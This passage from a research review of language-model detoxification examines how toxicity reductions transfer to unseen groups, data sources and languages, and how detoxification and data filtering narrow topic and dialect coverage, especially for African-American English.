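| UniDetox, low rate | 0.30; 0.18 | 0.37; 0.28 | 0.20; 0.13 | 0.35; 0.20 |
| UniDetox, high rate | 0.25; 0.16 | 0.13; 0.06 | 0.17; 0.10 | 0.14; 0.09 |

LM-Steer shifts the numerical representations of words away from a toxic direction. Its two GPT-2 XL scores are identical, as are the corresponding averages of the highest scores, so one pair may be a copying error.

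At the high rate, UniDetox's transfer ratios are 0.99 for GPT-2 XL, 1.13 for OPT, 1.16 for Falcon and 1.00 for Llama 2, so it had about as large an effect on disability as on the seen categories, or a larger one. With Detoxify as the scorer, the ratios are 1.24 for OPT, 1.09 for Falcon and 0.94 for Llama 2. Lu and colleagues state that UniDetox gave the best results on these three models, but DExperts did better on Falcon with either scorer, although its output had much higher perplexity.

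Lu and colleagues also tested a baseline of ordinary GPT-2 XL text, which they sampled without using the toxic copy. This text contains no information from the hate speech, so the distinction between seen and unseen categories doesn't apply to it. Training on it still reduced toxicity on three of the four models, with ratios of 1.26, 1.32 and 1.03. On those models, the reduction was between about two-fifths and two-thirds of UniDetox's at the same learning rate, both for the seen categories and for disability. A ratio near 1 can therefore come from a general change in how the model writes.

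One such change may be a shift towards newspaper prose. The most distinctive words in UniDetox's 640 texts include "mr", "ms", "monday" and "declined", none of which are on the corresponding list for ordinary GPT-2 XL text. When Lu and colleagues gave the treated GPT-2 XL a prompt about prejudice against bisexual people, one continuation attributed the statement to "a new study released Wednesday", and the other four also read like news or commentary. Journalists rarely insult people in news reports, so a model that imitates those reports will be less toxic on every topic. This reduction is real, but it can happen without the model learning what makes a sentence abusive.

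Disability was also not completely unseen. Lu and colleagues chose the number of training steps using the average toxicity across all categories in their tuning set, which apparently included disability. This probably matters little, because it affected only that one setting.

The small number of prompts matters more. Two of ToxiGen's 13 groups are about disability, so if the groups are about equally common among the 940 test statements, roughly 145 statements concern it. A toxicity probability of 0.25 then has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. The paper's standard deviations are smaller because they measure only the variation between five runs on the same prompts.

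The low-rate version of UniDetox made the one chat model in the experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat, more toxic. Its toxicity probability, as measured by Detoxify, rose from 0.39 to 0.44 on the seen categories and from 0.26 to 0.30 on disability. The UniDetox texts came from a base model, so training on them may have weakened the chat model's safety training, much as training on ordinary instructions did in the experiments by Hawkins and colleagues.

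### Rewritten hate speech

Shao and colleagues used the same split in 2026 to test their method, HSPD, which rewrites the hate speech, selects the best rewrites and fine-tunes other models on them. While a language model rewrites a text, HSPD runs a small model trained on the hate speech beside it and lowers the probability of the tokens that the small model favours most strongly.

They reran UniDetox for comparison. The toxicity probabilities below come from Detoxify.

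| Model | Seen, HSPD | Disability, HSPD | HSPD ratio | UniDetox ratio | Disability, after UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.18 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.56 → 0.15 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.28 |

HSPD has the lower transfer ratio on all four models because it works so well on the seen categories, yet on three of them it leaves less toxicity on disability prompts. It is therefore the better choice for minimizing toxicity, if the repetitive output described earlier is acceptable. The transfer ratio is more useful for comparing how much each method depends on its training topics.

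The figures are not precise to two decimal places. The two research groups measured 0.49 and 0.55 for the untreated Llama 2 on disability prompts in what should be the same test. HSPD also uses Detoxify to choose between rewrites, and the same classifier then scores the trained model.

An experiment that removed parts of HSPD shows where the transfer is weakest. With rewriting by instruction alone, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability was 0.48 on the seen categories and 0.38 on disability. Adding the model trained on hate speech, but not the final selection, lowered these to 0.26 and 0.29, which are 52% and 28% below the untreated model (a ratio of 0.53). The model trained on hate speech therefore helped much more on the groups covered by its training data. Unlike the UniDetox results, this is what one would expect if knowledge about abuse were partly specific to the group targeted.

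Shao and colleagues point out that they tested a new category of toxicity, not a new domain (a different source of data). The source does change, from hate speech written by people to statements written by GPT-3, but it changes for the seen categories too, so the ratio cannot measure the effect of a new source.

### Steering vectors from another dataset

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, tested a change of source more directly. Their method steers a few of a model's attention heads while it writes. To choose the heads, it estimates for each one the probability that a text would be toxic with a certain signal from that head and non-toxic without it:

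$$\text{PNS}=P\big(Y(Z\neq z)\neq y,\;Y(Z=z)=y\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the head's signal, $Y$ is the label "toxic" or "non-toxic", and PNS is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the signal, so the method estimates a lower bound on PNS. During generation, it shifts each chosen head's output by $\alpha\sigma v$. The vector $v$ is the average difference between the head's outputs for non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, $\sigma$ measures spread, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift.

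Wang and colleagues computed $v$ from ToxiGen and used it on two other sets, Implicit Hate (veiled hate speech) and ParaDetox (toxic sentences with polite rewrites by people). They also report results for vectors computed from each of those sets, which allows the better kind of comparison, between two sources of training data on the same prompts. The table gives average Detoxify scores.

| Model | Heads; strength | Test set | Untreated | Vector from test set | Vector from ToxiGen | Transfer ratio |
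|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36; 5 | Implicit Hate | 0.299 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18; 5 | Implicit Hate | 0.299 | 0.263 | 0.276 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 18; 2 | Implicit Hate | 0.236 | 0.179 | 0.183 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 10; 2 | Implicit Hate | 0.236 | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36; 5 | ParaDetox | 0.475 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18; 10 | ParaDetox | 0.475 | 0.298 | 0.299 | 0.99 |
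| Mistral 7B | 5; 5 | ParaDetox | 0.310 | 0.248 | 0.280 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 10; 5 | ParaDetox | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.310 | 0.00 |

The last ratio is not very informative, because even the vector from ParaDetox hardly worked with those settings. Of the other seven cases, transfer was nearly complete in four and partial in three. Wang and colleagues call this strong robustness, which is fair for Llama 3 with enough heads or strength but overstates the result for Mistral on ParaDetox.

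The results may differ between test sets partly because of how the sentence pairs were written. The same language model, Vicuna-13B, wrote the toxic and non-toxic versions for both ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, so a vector from one may suit the other partly because it captures Vicuna's writing style. People wrote the rewrites in ParaDetox, so it is a cleaner test of whether a vector works on a new source. Llama 3 passed that test, so Vicuna's style can't be the full explanation.

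The steered models still wrote acceptable text. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, and Llama 3 steered with ToxiGen vectors (36 heads) scored 1.32 on Implicit Hate and 1.28 on ParaDetox, compared with 1.40 and 1.47 for the unsteered model. In a different experiment, where the vectors and prompts came from the same dataset, two people rated Llama 3's outputs for 60 prompts. With steering, average fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79, and the share of outputs rated toxic fell from 0.240 to 0.184.

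These ratings are weak evidence about toxicity. Two raters judged 60 outputs, and the difference amounts to about seven of the 120 judgments. The reported shares do not correspond to whole numbers of judgments, so some judgments may be missing. Both raters co-wrote the paper. They did not know which method had produced each output, but their instructions included a sentence that appears in the paper as an example of CausalDetox's output. The fluency result is more convincing because the loss was small and the raters agreed 91% of the time.

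### From open abuse to polite hate

Surana and colleagues replicated DExperts and also tested it on a different form of toxicity. Steering left no toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts, but 1.5% of outputs on ToxiGen were still toxic, including stereotypes presented as statistics, coded language, and backhanded compliments. Surana and colleagues attribute this to the toxic helper model's training data, which contained openly abusive comments but rarely this kind of hate.

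The explanation is plausible but untested, because the unsteered model's score on ToxiGen is missing. If that score was also 1.5%, steering had no effect, but if it was 15%, steering removed 90% of the toxic outputs. The steered model's true rate of veiled hate may be higher than 1.5%, because Perspective often misses polite contempt.

Surana and colleagues also report that steering took 3.2 seconds per continuation on ToxiGen, compared with 2.0 seconds on RealToxicityPrompts. They interpret this as a second penalty for difficult prompts. But they allowed 30 tokens on ToxiGen and 20 on RealToxicityPrompts, and that difference alone would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds.

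Lu and colleagues show that DExperts can work on ToxiGen when its toxic helper is trained on hate speech instead of general comments. On Falcon, it halved the toxicity probability for the seen categories from 0.60 to 0.30, as measured by Detoxify. They used the same strength setting as the replication, 1.5, but a different base model, a different number of continuations per prompt, and no helper trained on non-toxic text. The result therefore doesn't prove that the training data made the difference. A researcher could check this by training one helper on open insults and another on veiled hate, then comparing them on the same prompts with the same base model.

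### From one language to another

Results conflict most on transfer between languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained multilingual models with preference optimisation on English pairs only and found that toxicity also fell in other languages. They attribute this to shared components that, across several languages, respond to toxic text and make toxic words more probable, so reducing a component's activity in English also reduces it in the other languages.

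Li, Yong and Bach checked a prediction of this explanation with a bilingual retrieval test, which uses the model's internal representation of an English sentence to find the closest sentence in another language. If the model represents both languages similarly, the closest sentence will usually be the translation. They found that success on this test predicted how well detoxification transferred to a language.

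They used Perspective to measure toxicity, which limited them to languages with at least a moderate amount of text. They also did not examine how much culture-specific toxicity fell. Abuse in a new language often has new targets. For example, a method built on American insults may have used no examples of abuse based on caste.

In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) got much less consistent results with a simpler method. They fine-tuned four multilingual models on only 300 neutral sentences in one language, then asked each model to complete toxic and neutral sentences in seven languages. The table shows the results for one model, Aya Expanse 8B. Toxicity is the average Perspective score multiplied by 100, and all figures are averages over the test languages.

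| Training language | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, neutral prompts | Perplexity, neutral set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 10.5 | 35 |
| Spanish | 12.7 | 11.7 | 123 |
| German | 13.6 | 14.7 | 24 |
| Arabic | 19.7 | 15.1 | 30 |
| Russian | 21.7 | 11.9 | 35 |
| English | 26.2 | 21.0 | 41 |
| Hindi | 31.2 | 22.7 | 35 |
| Chinese | 33.4 | 23.7 | 33 |

Training on Spanish or German nearly halved toxicity after toxic prompts, while training on English, Hindi or Chinese increased it. After neutral prompts, every trained version was more toxic than the untreated model, and the English version was twice as toxic. Spanish training, which reduced toxicity after toxic prompts the most, also more than tripled perplexity on the neutral set. A test limited to toxic prompts would have missed both problems.

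Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on similar scripts and on how much of each language the model saw in its original training. The English results are hard to reconcile with this, because English uses the same script as Spanish and German and usually dominates training data. Their discussion reports an average improvement of 2.34 points for English, but their table lists that figure for Arabic and shows that English made toxicity worse by 1.97 points. The tables also have a column for Amharic, which is not among the seven languages in the study, and none for Chinese. The results for individual test languages are therefore unreliable, although wrong column labels would not affect the averages.

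When Beniwal and colleagues trained another model, mT5-large, its toxicity after toxic prompts fell by 16 to 17 points whichever training language they used. Perplexity on the neutral set rose in every case, from 70 to between 86 and 112. Because the choice of training language made so little difference, the fall in toxicity probably comes from a general change in the output, as with the ordinary GPT-2 XL text in the UniDetox experiment.

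Newer studies of other methods also find limits. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) edited chat models with English examples and tested them on translated attacks. For most models, the protection did not carry over well. The main exception was Qwen2 7B edited with DINM, the method that did best on new attack prompts in SafeEdit. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a model on English data for a different task, detecting and rewriting harmful text. The model did particularly poorly on slurs in other languages. Slurs seldom have a direct translation, so English training has little to transfer. Training on 1,000 examples from each dataset preserved the model's abilities in other languages better than training on all the data.

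Dan and colleagues conclude from their survey that safety transfers unreliably between languages, especially to languages with little training text or complex word forms. Li, Yong and Bach's success with preference optimisation is compatible with this, because they tested neither languages with little training text nor local forms of abuse.

### Whether one unseen group is enough

The disability results don't establish that UniDetox and HSPD have given models a general notion of toxicity. A method that only avoids certain words could also produce such results if people use those words against several groups. The same caution applies to Lu and colleagues' description of UniDetox, LM-Steer, DExperts and task arithmetic as all generalising strongly to unseen domains.

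A method that has learned only a list of words can have almost the same transfer ratio as HSPD on GPT-2 XL. Suppose 90% of the toxic continuations about the seen groups contain a common insult such as "stupid", "disgusting" or "subhuman", as do 70% of those about disability, and the rest use insults specific to the group. If the method removes 60% of the continuations with common insults and none of the others, toxicity falls by 54% on the seen groups and 42% on disability, a transfer ratio of 0.78.

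Toxic text about disability is especially likely to share words with toxic text about the seen groups, because many everyday insults began as terms for disabled people. The hate speech set labels a text by its target, so a disability slur aimed at a woman counts as hate about gender and stays in the training data. Researchers could measure the effect of these shared words by splitting the toxic continuations about disability by whether their insults occur in the training data. If toxicity fell as much among those whose insults do not, shared vocabulary could not explain the drop.

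Withholding a single category also gives a sample of only one. If researchers withheld race, religion, gender and sexual orientation in turn as well, they would have five ratios, and the lowest would be the most informative. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues report doing this.

None of these experiments withholds a political topic from the training data. Lu and colleagues' training examples include hate against immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers and foreigners, as well as racial groups. ToxiGen has no category for politicians, parties or voters. Political abuse often attacks people for their opinions, with words like "traitor", "sheep" or "bootlicker" that are probably rare in hate speech about disability or religion. A method's success on disability is therefore weak evidence that it would reduce abuse in an argument about taxes.

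Immigration would be a practical first topic to withhold, because the hate speech set already labels the relevant entries. A researcher could build one version of the method with the entries about immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers and foreigners and another without them, then give both the same prompts about immigration. Testing on abuse between supporters of rival parties would require a separate collection. Both tests would also need civil prompts about the withheld topic, to check that the model still writes about it.

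## Content coverage

Content coverage is the range of topics and groups a model can still write about, and the range of dialects it can still write in. A model that avoids the topic of immigration has lost coverage, even if its writing on other subjects is fluent, varied and polite. Welbl and colleagues distinguish topic coverage, the ability to model text about different groups of people, from dialect coverage, the ability to model text by people who write in different dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) mentions a real case of lost topic coverage in Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

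The usual checks of usefulness don't show whether a model has learned to avoid a topic. Lu and colleagues, for example, checked UniDetox with perplexity, distinct n-grams and MMLU, but a model that had learned to avoid immigration could pass all three.

| Check | What it measures | Likely result for a model that avoids immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | Fluency | Good, because its sentences on other subjects read well |
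| Distinct n-grams | Variety of wording | Good, because there are plenty of other subjects |
| MMLU | General ability | Almost unchanged, because few questions concern immigration and the model only has to pick an answer |

Testing coverage requires text or prompts on the subject itself. For immigration, for example, a researcher can measure the model's loss on civil articles to see how well it still predicts such text, or give it civil prompts and see whether it stays on the subject.

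### Filtering the training data

Two experiments from 2021 showed that detoxification can reduce coverage. In one, Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, then retrained it from scratch on three filtered versions of C4. The filters removed every document that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments, so the filters also removed many documents the classifier was unsure about.

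The table gives the loss on web documents that scored below 0.1, on web documents that scored 0.5 or more, and on Wikipedia articles. The last column gives accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic | Loss, most toxic | Loss, Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
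| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

With the strictest filter, loss rose by 7% on the least toxic text and by 34% on the most toxic. Perplexity, which is easier to interpret, rose by 19% on the least toxic text and was about two and a half times as high on the most toxic.

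The smaller model in the last row helps to separate coverage from general ability. Its loss is higher than the large unfiltered model's by similar amounts on the least toxic text (0.25) and the most toxic (0.29). The strictly filtered model has about the same average loss as the smaller model, but its increases over the large unfiltered model are 0.17 on the least toxic text and 0.90 on the most toxic. Some of that increase is intended, since a detoxified model should assign low probability to abuse. The rest may be on harmless text that Perspective scores as highly toxic.

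Welbl and colleagues measured the loss gap, which is the rise in loss after filtering, on harmless text about different groups. The text came from BOLD, the prompt set taken from Wikipedia. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose least for text about European Americans and most for text about Hispanic Americans.

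Comparing only the losses after filtering could have hidden the Hispanic American result. Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. The filtered model might therefore have looked about equally good on text about both groups.

To compare dialects, Welbl and colleagues measured the loss on the two kinds of tweets they also used as prompts. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on the others, and filtering increased the difference. The classifier's bias probably explains part of the increase. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others, so a filter based on its scores should remove a larger share of the web text in that dialect.

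The experiment probably understates the total loss of coverage, because even its "unfiltered" model was trained on C4, whose creators had already removed every page containing a word from a block list. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) counted the documents in African-American English in C4 with and without the block list. The list reduced their number by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole collection shrank by only about 8%. These counts are rough, since native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked. The list also partly served its purpose, because the documents it removed included many that the same speakers thought a model should not imitate.

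### Dialect and identity in tweets

In the other 2021 experiment, Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways. DAPT trained it further on non-toxic comments, PPLM and GeDi steered its output during generation, and an output filter sampled ten continuations and returned the least toxic one. All four methods used training data from Civil Comments, a large set of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

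The test texts were tweets in African-American English, each paired with a human rewrite in mainstream English. Since each pair has the same content, a difference in perplexity should come mainly from the dialect. Xu and colleagues also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Perplexity rose on all of these texts, but least on the non-toxic tweets in mainstream English. With PPLM, it became 2.1 times as high on those tweets and 4.3 times as high on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Loss therefore rose by $\ln 2.1\approx 0.74$ on the first group and $\ln 4.3\approx 1.46$ on the second, a difference of 0.72. That difference is less certain than the one between dialects, because the tweets that mentioned minorities came from another source and were not rewritten versions of the mainstream ones.

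Stronger detoxification made the disparity worse. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on mainstream English, and the ratio approached 400 as Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi. GeDi multiplies the probabilities of the words it penalises by very small numbers, so a few such words in a tweet can raise perplexity enormously. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that GeDi's output was 400 times worse. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used one-hundredth of that strength in their main comparison.

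Xu and colleagues also used human raters as a check that doesn't depend on probabilities. They gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had them add 30 tokens. For each prompt, three crowdworkers compared a continuation from GPT-2 with one from a detoxified model and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was closer to the prompt in style, and which stayed closer to its topic.

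All four methods reduced toxicity, but on every measure of quality their continuations were worse after African-American English prompts than after mainstream ones. The drop was largest for topicality. After African-American English prompts, every method's continuations tended to change the subject, and raters preferred GeDi's for topicality only half as often as after mainstream prompts. In one example, the writer of the prompt describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. The model trained on non-toxic comments continued the confrontation after the mainstream version, but after the African-American English version it wrote "in a dress because I'm in my 60s, but my husband had".

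The exact percentages are uncertain because the 50 prompts per dialect were divided among four methods. Xu and colleagues blame the bias partly on crowdworkers who labelled African-American English as toxic because they did not know it well, and the same unfamiliarity could have affected the raters' judgments of fluency and topic. Still, the ratings and the perplexities both show the same dialect losing more.

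Xu and colleagues left the output filter out of their perplexity results because it acts after the model has written its text and so leaves the model's own perplexity unchanged. But the filter was among the methods that changed the subject, and people could see this harm in its output even though perplexity did not reflect it.

### How loss can hide lost coverage

Welbl and colleagues calculated the loss of the model and the filter together and proved that it can stay low even when the filter almost eliminates a subject. A low combined loss therefore does not show that the subject is still covered.

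Suppose a program draws a text $x$ from the model, accepts it with probability $a(x)$, and otherwise draws again until it accepts one. The probability that a reader receives $x$ is then

$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,a(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's own probability. $Z$ is the average chance of acceptance, so it can't exceed 1, and dividing by it can't make $p'(x)$ smaller. If the filter accepts every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it follows that $p'(x)\ge \varepsilon\,p(x)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens $n$ gives

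$$\text{loss after filtering}\;\le\;\text{loss before filtering}-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

Suppose a filter accepts one in 100 texts about immigration and all texts on other topics. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $n=100$, the loss per token on texts about immigration rises by at most $4.6/100=0.046$, about a quarter of the rise that strict filtering caused on the least toxic web text. A rise this small could easily be overlooked, even though, if 3% of the model's texts were about immigration before filtering, only 0.03% are afterwards.

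The average changes so little because the filter affects a text only once. Given that a text is about immigration, the filtered system predicts the details as well as before, so the single penalty of 4.6 is spread over all 100 tokens. The bound falls to 0.005 with 1,000 tokens and rises to 0.23 with 20, so lost coverage is easier to detect in short texts such as tweets than in long articles.

Welbl and colleagues also calculated loss gaps for a filter that draws four texts and keeps the least toxic. On BOLD, the gap was at most 0.13 for every gender and ethnic group they tested. They warn that this is not evidence that the filter is fair, since a filter that flagged every mention of an actress could also have a small gap.

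The same problem can occur when developers filter the training data. A model that learned the filtered data perfectly would write the same mixture of texts as an unfiltered model with an output filter, so the missing subject would be just as hard to detect from its loss. Real training is imperfect, so the loss gap may be larger than the bound. A large loss gap on a subject is therefore good evidence of lost coverage, but a small one is poor evidence that coverage is intact.

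Counting the sampled texts on each topic would reveal the problem. Out of 10,000 texts sampled without a prompt, about 300 would be about immigration before filtering and about three afterwards. A researcher can also measure the loss on the word that introduces the topic, rather than the average over the whole text, because most of the increase in loss is on that word.

The same arithmetic can explain why a filter makes a model change the subject. Suppose 90% of the unfiltered continuations of a prompt about immigration stay on the subject, and the filter accepts one in 100 of those but all of the others. The share that stays on the subject is then

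$$\frac{0.90\times 0.01}{0.90\times 0.01+0.10}\approx 8\%$$

Every continuation the reader sees may be fluent and civil, but 92% of them have wandered off.

### Measuring coverage directly

People can judge whether a continuation stays on topic, but the result depends on the prompts. Welbl and colleagues asked raters whether continuations were consistent with the prompt in topic and style. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the average rating was 0.92 for the unfiltered model, 0.90 for the strictly filtered one and 0.96 with PPLM, where 1 is fully consistent. These ratings don't show the losses on dialect and minority groups, probably because few of the prompts concerned either. A fair test needs raters who know the dialect and enough prompts on each subject of interest to report its results separately.

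A cheaper method is to compute how similar the continuation is to its prompt. A program turns both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then measures the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two embeddings, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *CMD* and found a serious flaw in it. When a prompt is abusive, an abusive continuation resembles it more than a civil one does, so a successful detoxification method lowers the similarity even if the model stays on the subject.

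In Tang and colleagues' own results, ranking three systems by similarity alone would have put the most toxic one first. One of the systems, CMD, trains a model to replace the toxic parts of a prompt with harmless wording and then continue from the cleaned version. The other two use separate programs for these steps. The system with the highest similarity, 46.7 out of 100, also had the highest expected maximum toxicity, 0.38. CMD had the lowest similarity and toxicity, at 44.0 and 0.18.

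Using only civil prompts avoids most of this problem, and these prompts matter most for coverage. For abusive prompts, a researcher could borrow an idea from evaluating rewrites of toxic sentences. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) scores an output by its combined similarity to the input and to a human rewrite, because comparing it with the input alone works badly when a good answer needs different words. A continuation has no correct rewrite, but the untreated model's civil continuations of the same prompt could serve as references.

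In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) looked inside language models to see which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. They detoxified two small chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, by fine-tuning on reasoned replies to hate speech or by reinforcement learning with a hate speech classifier as the reward. The two methods reduced toxicity by similar amounts. On RedPajama, for instance, the share of toxic answers to toxic prompts fell from 0.13 to 0.09 with fine-tuning and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning.

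For each word the model wrote, Scalena and colleagues calculated how sensitive its choice was to small changes in each token of the prompt. They scaled these sensitivities to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i w_i\ln w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share belonging to token $i$. If ten prompt tokens matter equally, $H$ is 2.30. If one of them has 91% of the influence and the other nine have 1% each, $H$ is 0.50. Fine-tuning spread the influence more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement learning hardly changed it. In the models without fine-tuning, the first few words of an answer depended heavily on particular parts of the prompt.

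An even spread could mean that the model considered the whole prompt, or that no part of the prompt mattered much. The shares always add up to 1, so they show how influence is divided within the prompt but not how much there is in total. In one example, the prompt insulted Black people's looks and voices, and the fine-tuned Falcon model replied that the statement was offensive and inappropriate, and that it reinforced stereotypes. With small changes, this reply would fit almost any hateful prompt, which is a reason for caution about treating an even spread as a sign that the model considered the whole prompt.

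A simpler measure would test this directly. The researcher takes a continuation $c$ from the detoxified model and uses the untreated model to calculate how much more probable it is after its own prompt than after a random prompt from the same test:

$$\text{fit}=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\ln p(c\mid\text{own prompt})-\ln p(c\mid\text{other prompt})\Big]$$

A reply that suits every prompt equally well has a fit near zero, however fluent it is. If the fit falls after detoxification on prompts about immigration but not on prompts about football, the model has probably started to avoid discussing immigration. Some of the random prompts should also be about immigration, since otherwise a model could get a high fit just by mentioning the subject and ignoring the rest of the prompt.

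### Evidence from larger models

Researchers have seldom repeated the 2021 experiments on larger models. Beniwal and colleagues measured perplexity on neutral text before and after detoxifying models with 8 billion parameters, but they broke down the results by language, not by topic, group or dialect. Most other relevant work from 2025 and 2026 examines training data or finished chat models and doesn't compare a model before and after detoxification.

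Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less willing to publish their filters and data. This is one obstacle to testing, because outsiders can't train an unfiltered version for comparison without the filters and data.

Stranisci and Hardmeier instead applied seven filters to web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Toxicity classifiers removed very few. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed 0.13% of mentions of Western women and 0.11% of mentions of Western men. The classifier used for Dolma, an open training collection, removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively, and a list of sexual words removed 4.2% and 2.3%. These filters removed far less than the one that discarded 78% of C4, so they may cause much smaller gaps in coverage than the 2021 experiment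 did. Small groups can still lose a large share of their mentions even when the average loss is low. Among Western women, for example, the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors.

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check a chat model's input and output. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They are therefore better evidence of which filter catches which sentences than of how much text about a group is removed.

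Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Political opinion was a common reason for keeping a sentence. All three guardrails but none of the filters flagged one sentence that accused the Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba, flagged some sentences that had passed every filter, 22.8% of them for political sensitivity. Political coverage may therefore depend more on what developers do after training than on toxicity filters.

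Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web texts and found that 13 were more likely to remove African-American English than mainstream English. The dialect made up less than 0.2% of documents in each of the 12 training collections they examined. A model trained on so little of the dialect may write it badly even without being detoxified.

Current chat models favour mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets in African-American English and their standard English translations. Even when the first half of a tweet was in African-American English, every model assigned a higher probability to the standard English version of the second half. Perplexity on the dialect was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high as on standard English. Some of this difference may arise because a language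 model wrote the translations, and such text tends to be easy for other language models to predict.

The models seem able to write more African-American English than they normally do. When the researchers shifted the activations in four layers towards those typical of the dialect, the models chose the continuation in the matching dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Their choices after standard English openings changed by at most three points. In a blind comparison of 200 pairs of continuations, native speakers on the research team judged the one written with the shift a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the one written without it 10% of the time.

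Commercial models behave similarly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman and Demeester (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to continue 100 excerpts from real conversations. Both used less of the dialect than the human speakers had, and Gemini used the least when its reasoning mode was on. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models used too few of the dialect's grammatical features. The models' texts were more positive than people's but relied on stereotypes about Black Americans' upbringing. A toxicity scorer would probably rate such texts as harmless because their tone is positive.

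How much dialect a model should write depends on its users and its purpose. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote mainstream English, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites another in which users wanted to choose when a model used the dialect. It may be enough for a chatbot to understand the dialect and write it on request. A program that completes or edits a user's own text has to match the dialect without being asked, or it will replace the user's voice with another.

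None of these studies shows how much of the preference for mainstream English comes from detoxification. Some developers publish both a base model and the chat model they made from it, which allows a partial test. A researcher could measure both models' loss on the same pairs of tweets and calculate how much more it rises from base to chat model on African-American English than on mainstream English. That difference would include the effects of all the chat training, so isolating detoxification would still require training two chat models that differ only in whether their examples discourage abuse.

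## The trade-off between less toxicity and wider coverage

Most detoxification methods have a strength setting, such as a filter's threshold or the size of a steering step. Increasing the strength usually lowers toxicity but makes the model worse in some other way. For example, the model may cover a narrower range of subjects. If two papers each report a single setting, their results may differ only because one applied its method more strongly.

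### Trade-off curves

A researcher draws a trade-off curve by running one method at several strengths, measuring toxicity and an unwanted side effect at each, and plotting one against the other. In the invented example below, the models continue civil prompts about immigration, and the side effect is the fall, in percentage points, in the share of continuations that stay on the subject.

| Strength | Cost | Toxicity probability, method A | Toxicity probability, method B |
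|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 points | 30% | 22% |
| Medium | 6 points | 20% | 14% |
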